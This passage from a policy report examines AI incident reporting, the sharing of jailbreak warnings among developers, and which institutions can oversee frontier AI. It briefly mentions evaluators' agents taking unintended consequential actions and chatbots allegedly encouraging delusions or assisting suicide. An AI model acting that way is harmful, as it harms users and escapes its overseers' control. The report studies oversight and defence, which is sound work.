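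The limits on capability that OpenAI proposed in November are a much harder case. If the leading developers agreed not to release models above a certain capability level, they would be jointly restricting what they sell, even if their reasons were good. Governments could remove the legal doubt by setting the limits themselves or passing a specific exemption. An informal assurance from officials would be weaker, because it would not stop private lawsuits or bind the next administration.

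Fear of liability also affects what companies tell one another and what they report to regulators. The Forum argues that companies will share less about problems if doing so triggers a duty to report them to a regulator. It would therefore leave near-misses mostly to voluntary channels, whereas GovAI wants governments to receive reports on them. The Forum is probably right about the incentive, but its members also have an interest in keeping regulators out. If near-misses were reported only to the Forum, six companies might learn from them while officials never saw the pattern. If companies had to report an event whether or not they had told their rivals, they would no longer have this reason to keep it from them.

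### Whether the 2015 Act is in force

The main American protection for sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers companies that share signs of cyber threats with the federal government or one another. Roll Call notes that the act also protects them from competition law. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* adds that the shared information is exempt from public records requests, and that companies do not lose legal privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers confidential, by sharing it.

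The Act's protections were in force on 8 December 2026 and were due to end on 11 December unless Congress extended them. Reports conflict because the Act has lapsed and returned more than once. In an account of the White House memo of 7 December, Stan writes that the protections lapsed in January, which is correct, but that lapse lasted only four days.

| Dates | Status |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
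| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 11 December 2026 | In force |

Cybersecurity Dive reported the Act's first revival. The second ran until 30 September (Orrick, *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*, 2026). A spending law signed on 2 September moved the end date to 11 December (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). On 8 December the House introduced another temporary spending bill, which would fund the government until 19 March and extend the Act again (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026).

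A longer renewal has support from both parties. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks and utilities want one until 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a longer renewal. He wants the law to forbid federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Paul's party is about to lose control of the Senate, so the deadlock may end in 2027.

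It is unclear how much the lapses have reduced sharing. During the first, officials and executives feared that companies worried about legal risk were giving the government less information. Daniel told Roll Call a year later that he had not seen much change, though the uncertainty may have put off organisations that were thinking of starting to share. Both could be true, since companies with established habits and contracts would carry on, while a newcomer's lawyers would advise waiting. This matters for AI because many of the companies that need to share, such as small developers and firms that run agents, are newcomers.

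Even a permanent Act would leave gaps. The Act covers ways of defeating a security control, which may include a jailbreak that helps someone hack a company. It probably doesn't cover evidence that a model can help design a pathogen, or an agent that files false visa applications. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would like Congress to add subjects such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model. He favours renewing the Act unchanged for a few years while Congress works on this, which is sensible because a lapse would remove the existing protection.

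On 12 November the White House's AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. According to EconoTimes, the discussion produced no new rule. The December memo cannot replace the Act, because agencies generally have no power to stop private lawsuits.

### Protecting the public or the largest companies

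A developer that finds a new jailbreak may be the only one able to warn the others, and if it does not, even people who have never used any of the products could be harmed. Without an agreement, a company that spends money finding a flaw gets little in return for telling its rivals. An agreement makes it more likely that they will share their own findings.

Critics can point out that xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek were not members of the Forum in May 2026, though a jailbreak may work on their models as well. If members fix a flaw that other developers don't know about, attackers will move to the less protected models, and the members' products will look safer by comparison. The Forum intends to try sharing with other leading developers, which would reduce this advantage but still leave out small companies and most deployers.

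The members have also used the Forum to protect their business. Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working through the Forum to detect distillation, which US officials estimate costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. Preventing distillation may also improve safety, because a distilled copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. But stopping cheap competitors benefits the companies whether or not it makes anyone safer, and customers may lose if the copies would have been harmless and cheaper.

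Similar doubts apply to a standards body that the same three companies are planning. OpenAI confirmed the work in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be modelled on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies first wanted federal oversight, and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they now intend to go ahead without it. The stockbrokers' body answers to a federal regulator, which approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. Without such a check, the three companies could write standards that suit their own products and are too expensive for smaller rivals to meet.

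Sharing warnings is easier to defend than setting standards, because a warning does not prevent anyone from selling a model. The best way to answer the critics would be to send each warning to every developer whose model is likely to have the flaw, whether or not it is a member. But a warning is more likely to leak as more companies receive it. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking a warning, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%, with six recipients and about 45% with 30. The Forum could reduce the damage from a leak by sending the full details to a few companies and sending the rest a shorter version that has enough information to test for the flaw but no working example.

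### Measuring whether sharing works

The simplest measure is time. For each warning, the sender should record when it discovered the problem and when it sent the warning, and the recipient should record when someone read it and when a fix was in place. These four times show where the delay occurred. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about four weeks to send its email, and the agency that received it took another four days after reading it to tell Australia's cybersecurity agency, a delay that a faster warning would not have shortened.

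Another measure is the share of warnings that recipients act on, but it depends heavily on which deliveries are counted. Suppose the Forum sends 40 warnings to five companies each, which makes 200 deliveries. The company changes something in 90 cases, replies that the warning does not apply to its models in 50, and never replies in 60. The share acted on is 45% of all deliveries, or 60% if the Forum leaves out those that did not apply. Leaving out the unanswered ones too would raise the share to 100% and hide the main problem. The Forum should publish all the counts, which would not reveal any secrets.

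Even with a high response rate, companies could be making small changes that do not work. An outside tester could check by trying the shared jailbreaks 30 days later, along with similar ones that nobody shared. Suppose members' models block 80% of the shared jailbreaks and 60% of the others, while non-members' models block 50% and 45%. Members' models do 20 percentage points better on the shared jailbreaks than on the others. Non-members' models do 5 points better, perhaps because the shared jailbreaks were easier to block. The 15-point difference is a rough estimate of what sharing achieved, since members may also have worked harder on the flaws they considered serious enough to share.

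Real warnings may be too rare to reveal a broken channel in time. The Forum and CISA could send harmless test warnings without notice, including at weekends, and record how long someone with the authority to act takes to reply.

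## Judging which institutions can do the work

More than a dozen bodies now have some claim to the job of running such drills, reading the reports and acting on them. Six questions help decide what each can do.

1. Access to data: can it obtain logs, usage data and unreleased models?
2. Technical skill: can its staff understand what they obtain?
3. Independence: who pays it, who lets it in, and could either of them punish it for an unwelcome finding?
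4. Legal power: can it compel a company to answer, or to stop?
5. Speed: does it act in days, months or years?
6. Trust: will the people who must report to it tell it what went wrong?

No institution is likely to do well on all six, because some of them conflict. For example, companies confide less in an agency that can fine them, and an agency that checks every finding will warn people late.

In the table, a body rates high for data if it can demand records, medium if companies supply them by agreement or in summary form, and low if it relies mostly on public sources. The other ratings are rougher judgements, and a reasonable reader could rate many of them one step higher or lower.

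| Body | Data | Skill | Independence | Legal power | Speed | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre at NIST (CAISSI) | Medium | Medium | Low | None | High | Medium |
| NSA's AI security centre | Medium | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| CISA | Medium | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| White House task force | Medium | Low | Low | Low | High | Low |
| UK AI Security Institute | Medium | High | Medium | None | High | High |
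| EU AI Office | High | Medium | High | High | Low | Low |
| State reporting offices | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | High | Low | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Frontier Model Forum | Medium | High | Low | None | High | High |
| METR and similar evaluators | Medium | High | Medium | None | Medium | High |
| Incident databases | Low | Medium | High | None | Medium | Medium |
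| Universities | Low | High | High | None | Low | Medium |
| OECD and the UN's scientific panel | Low | Medium | High | None | Low | Medium |

A body's lowest rating on the tests a task depends on is a better guide to whether it can do that task than the sum of its ratings, because strength on one test seldom makes up for weakness on another. For example, even a skilled investigator will not find the cause without access to the logs.

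### The American federal agencies

CAISI, the US safety institute, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Its mandate is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that its latest agreements also provide for assessments after release. But CAISSI can't require any developer to take part.

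The centre is also supposed to help the industry it tests. Its mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and a presentation by NIST (2026) put the spread of AI through the US economy first among the centre's focus areas. An agency that promotes a product has a reason to keep quiet about the product's faults. Congress faced this problem with the Federal Aviation Administration. In 1996, after an airliner crash killed 110 people, it removed the agency's duty to promote aviation.

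CAISSI has little money or stability. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre's director was hired and fired within days in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The centre still issues guidance, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much AI adds to what people can do.

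CAISSI's officials have also begun to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays news that three senior officials would move there, and that six months earlier the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. Supporters told ABC News that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials could soften its findings to please the industry. Both outcomes are possible. Outsiders can't see unpublished findings, so a simple safeguard would be a fixed deadline for the centre to publish each evaluation, with only dangerous details removed.

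The NSA has taken over an important part of the work. Under the June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough at cyberattacks to fall under the voluntary testing framework. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA design that framework, and need only consult NIST. By its own terms, this part of the order does not authorise any compulsory licence for new models.

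The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center appears to be its older Artificial Intelligence Security Center under a new name, since NSA web pages list both in the same part of the agency. Its staff know computer attacks well and can handle classified information. But the agency breaks into foreign systems, so it has a reason to keep secret any weakness a model finds instead of having it fixed. The NSA aims its advice particularly at people who defend military and national security systems, so a school or clinic would do better to get advice elsewhere.

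CISA is closer to ordinary organisations. Under the June order, it must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. It can issue binding cybersecurity directives to civilian federal agencies but not to AI developers, and it has lost staff and funding.

The White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has the most political weight but the shortest term. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120 days end on 12 February 2027. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

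The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notices or inadequate fixes, but discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting. A threat from the White House may be enough while the president is interested, but a reporting system has to outlast that interest, and the task force has not yet named a permanent agency to run it.

### Britain's institute and the EU's office

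The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the strongest public tester. It examines leading models before and after release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. It also has direct access to ministers. It wrote to the prime minister on 29 November, and the government published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026).

AISI needs its larger budget because its tests go out of date quickly. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, task length grows more than fivefold in a year, so a test that was hard when the institute set its annual budget may be easy before the year ends.

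AISI lacks legal power. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee pre-release access to models or disclosure of incidents. The committee, made up of members of Parliament, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, require incident reports or halt a release. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

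Giving AISI those powers could make developers less open with it. Parliament could instead give the powers to a separate regulator. The regulator could require a developer to submit a model, and could ask AISI to test it. Developers would still know that a bad result might reach the regulator, but the AISI engineers who tested the model would not decide the penalty.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers, and it does not depend on developers for money or access. But it has been slow so far. More than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, the Commission was still assessing answers to its questions. Some of the delay comes from doubt over whether the law covers internal tests. The office also faces US pressure because, under its mandate, CAISSI opposes European rules that Washington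 considers burdensome.

### State offices and consumer protection

California's incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which responds to wildfires and earthquakes. The office can pass on an urgent warning at any hour, but it was not set up to judge whether an AI developer's explanation of a failure makes sense. New York is putting its own office inside the Department of Financial Services, whose staff already inspect banks and insurers. This is a better starting point, though the new office will still have to compete for engineers with companies that pay far more. The two states will often receive reports about the same event, so they could share a technical team.

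Consumer-protection authorities have stronger powers and are already using them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer of 2026. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and change how it designs its models.

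Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

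These cases deal with harm to individuals, which the state reporting laws mostly leave out. They may also make internal records public, because each side can demand documents from the other. But the allegations are unproven, a verdict could take years, and a settlement might keep the most useful documents secret.

A law against deception is also easier to apply to what a company says than to what it does. If a developer promises that its product is safe for teenagers and it is not, the promise helps to prove the case. A rival with an equally dangerous product and vaguer advertising is harder to sue. The FTC can also act against unfair practices when a company has made no false promise, but it must show that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. Proving this for a chatbot requires evidence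 of cause and effect that researchers still lack. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of either kind, but it can impose an order and fine the company for breaking it.

The FTC also has a conflict that could discourage reporting. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the leaders of the White House task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force wants developers to report their failures at once, while the FTC has subpoenaed two of them about safety incidents. A careful company lawyer would consider that a report to the task force might reach the FTC. Aviation keeps its accident investigators separate from the regulator that punishes airlines, and the case for doing so with AI incidents is just as good. At the least, the task force could publish a rule on when it may pass a report to the FTC.

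### Who pays the outsiders, and who lets them in

Organizations outside government have much of the necessary skill but none of the legal power. They depend on developers for access and often for money.

The Frontier Model Forum is funded by its member companies, so it can pass on warnings quickly but can't be expected to criticise a member. METR is funded mainly by donations, but in the Hugging Face inquiry it could see only what OpenAI agreed to show. Commercial evaluators have a more obvious problem. If one has five developers as customers, each paying the same, it risks a fifth of its income by offending any of them, and there are so few leading developers that it can't easily replace a lost customer.

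Publicly funded bodies can also have conflicts of interest. In September 2026, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the government about Matt Clifford, chair of ARIA, a British agency that funds research with public money. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called it a clear conflict of interest that Clifford had taken a senior lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to stay at ARIA. She also asked whether the government would ever judge a conflict too serious to manage by having the person step back from particular decisions. Governments, evaluators and AI companies want to hire the same people, so every body in the table needs a published rule on outside jobs and on how soon its staff may join a company they have examined.

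Evaluators also need watching because they can cause incidents. Narayan's statement lists AISI itself among the organisations whose agents took consequential actions that nobody intended. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, notes that no regulator required Trajectory Labs or Epoch AI to publish an account of the October tests that reached Epoch's website, and that Trajectory admitted a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed three minimum standards for the industry: consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. Reporting laws aimed at the largest developers would leave out most evaluators, so developers and governments should write these standards into every testing contract.

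Universities and incident databases are freer to publish, mainly because they seldom have inside access that a company could withdraw. The OECD depends on its member governments and works at their pace. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year. The panel includes members from countries that have no safety institute, which makes it a good place to agree on what the evidence shows. However, it has no staff to inspect data centres, and governments could ignore conclusions they disliked.

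### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators learn a great deal from a company's own staff, so their independence depends partly on whether staff can talk to them safely. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reports both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

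OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

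Both accounts may be partly true. A company can have a legitimate rule about how staff send sensitive material to outsiders, and staff can break it while doing work the company asked for. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what the researchers sent, whether OpenAI's agreement with METR allowed it, and how OpenAI treated employees who broke the same rule for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI could let a reviewer accepted by both sides examine those points in private.

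The damage to evaluation does not depend on who was right. Suppose 20 employees know something an evaluator should hear, and each would normally have a 10% chance of mentioning it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the dismissals made each employee half as likely to speak, it would fall to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If only three employees knew, it would fall from 27% to 14%. An evaluator who heard nothing could not tell whether employees were holding something back or had nothing to report.

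The law gives such employees limited help. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who take certain warnings to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues, but not to a private evaluator. British members of Parliament include weak protection for whistleblowers among the ten gaps they identify. Days after the dismissals, they heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then questioned four developers about how they work with AISI, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

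A testing agreement could close much of the gap without new law. It could name the staff who may speak to the evaluator, list the few subjects they must avoid, provide a secure channel, and require the company to tell the evaluator if it disciplines any of those staff. If a company refused the last condition, the evaluator would have reason to trust the arrangement less.

### Who should do what

No institution can do all the work, but most tasks need only three or four of the six strengths.

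| Task | Tests that matter most | Best placed now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set indicators | Data, skill, independence | AISI for dangerous abilities; universities for effects on people | Usage data for the universities |
| Receive reports | Legal power, speed, trust | State offices in the US; the AI Office in the EU | Engineers to read the reports; near-misses |
| Investigate causes | Data, skill, independence, legal power | The AI Office, in the EU | Any such body in the US or UK |
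| Warn | Data, speed, trust | Developers and the Forum, then CISA and the sector centres | A route to victims outside those sectors |
| Study slow social effects | Data, skill, independence | Nobody; universities come closest | Usage data, and money for years of work |
| Enforce | Data, independence, legal power | The AI Office; the FTC and attorneys general for deception and unfair practices | A US body that can enforce safety promises directly |

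Engineers should not set the indicators alone. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that developers test their models with a typical adult user in mind, and that most testers are themselves adult technical professionals. A security researcher may recognise manipulation in a message that a child would take for ordinary conversation and an older person with cognitive impairment might not understand at all. Williams and Scurrell expect vulnerability to be greatest in childhood and old age, and find that existing protections are almost entirely for children. Their argument rests on selected cases, so it can't establish how much harm each age group suffers, but it is still a good reason to have paediatricians and specialists in ageing help choose the indicators.

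Some gaps are scientific, and a new agency would not fill them. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems that experts have not agreed on from problems where experts agree but companies fail to act. A regulator can deal with the second kind. If it enforced a test of monitoring that researchers had not yet worked out, companies would learn to pass the test without making anyone safer.

Tracking slow social effects is the clearest case of a task that no single institution is equipped to do. The FTC can demand usage data, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they measure harm to children from companion chatbots, but it does not follow thousands of people for years. Universities can run such studies but can't demand the data. Access to data is a greater obstacle than money. Paying 10,000 people $20 each to answer a questionnaire four times a year would cost $800,000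 annually, plus staff. EU law already gives vetted researchers a right to data from the largest social media platforms for studies of risks to society, and legislators could extend that right to chatbot data, with the consent of the people in the study.

No institution is clearly responsible for monitoring open-weight models either. A safety institute can test each important model when it comes out, as CAISSI did with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. After that, evidence of harm has to come from victims and from the police, banks and hospitals that deal with them, and none of these has the job of compiling it.

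### Five ways to fill the gaps

A statutory investigation board like aviation's would fill the largest gap among American institutions. The compulsory independent investigations that GovAI calls for would need such a board, or a power to appoint investigators. The main objections are cost and scarce staff. The aviation board spends about $140 million a year, 14 times CAISI's budget. A smaller board could still be useful if it chose its cases well. With 30 investigators in teams of five, and three months for each case, it could complete 24 investigations a year. If developers reported 240 serious incidents and near-misses a year, it could investigate one in ten, choosing most for their severity and a few at random.

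An information-sharing centre for the AI industry would be quicker and cheaper, because it needs no new law and companies trust a body that can't punish them. But without a law or the power to punish, it can't make anyone join or disclose anything. It would help with warnings but do little for the other tasks. Several projects of this kind are already under way, so merging them would help more than starting another.

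Licensed private auditors could reach many more companies than a government agency could, at the companies' expense. The Accord of September already includes a promise of outside audits, and a licence would let the government remove auditors who did poor work. But companies may hire whichever auditors are easiest to please. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) suggests a remedy. It reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that compared pollution auditors whom factories chose and paid with auditors who were assigned at random, were paid from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. The second group was about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. Auditing AI is harder than measuring smoke, but someone other than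 the developer could still choose the auditor.

Designating AI as critical infrastructure would place it alongside energy and water among the sectors the US government prioritizes for protection. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal from the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation to do this, with CISA in charge. Companies would get services, often free, such as threat intelligence and help responding to attacks. They might also have to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, because a 2022 law directs CISA to require this of companies in critical sectors.

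But the designation exists to protect an industry from attackers, and most of these harms come from the industry's own products. It would not help a patient who follows bad advice from one of them. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects a turf war over who would lead, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken prominent roles in AI. The proposal is a good way to protect data centres and prevent the theft of weights, but a weak general response to harm.

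Strengthening existing regulators may be the fastest way to protect people from particular uses. A medicines regulator knows hospitals, a banking regulator knows fraud, and both already have legal powers, though they do not always use those powers for monitoring. Williams and Scurrell cite a study in which only 9% of the AI tools registered with the US medicines and devices regulator had a plan for surveillance after release. Regulators could also miss a fault that crosses sectors. If one model caused a billing error in a bank and a missed diagnosis in a hospital, each regulator would see only one of the two. They would need a shared technical team, and CAISSI could do that job if it had more money and no duty to promote the industry.

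The developers would prefer to keep more control over this work. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let them set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can work, but safety and public trust require the government to take part.

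Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes adding a financial penalty to self-regulation. The leading developers would jointly own an insurer, which would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. Each company would help pay for the others' accidents, so each would have a reason to object to a careless rival. Neely points out that insurers did similar work before governments did. They paid for ship inspections in the nineteenth century and, from 1894, for tests of electrical devices that might start fires.

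Insurers care about harms that lead to claims. When a ship sank or a house burned down, the owner knew whom to ask for money. But a job applicant whom a model unfairly rejects may never find out, and a teenager who grows lonelier over two years has no event to claim for. Insurance could therefore make agent breaches rarer, especially if courts began to hold developers liable for them, but it may not reduce the harms that are hardest to trace.
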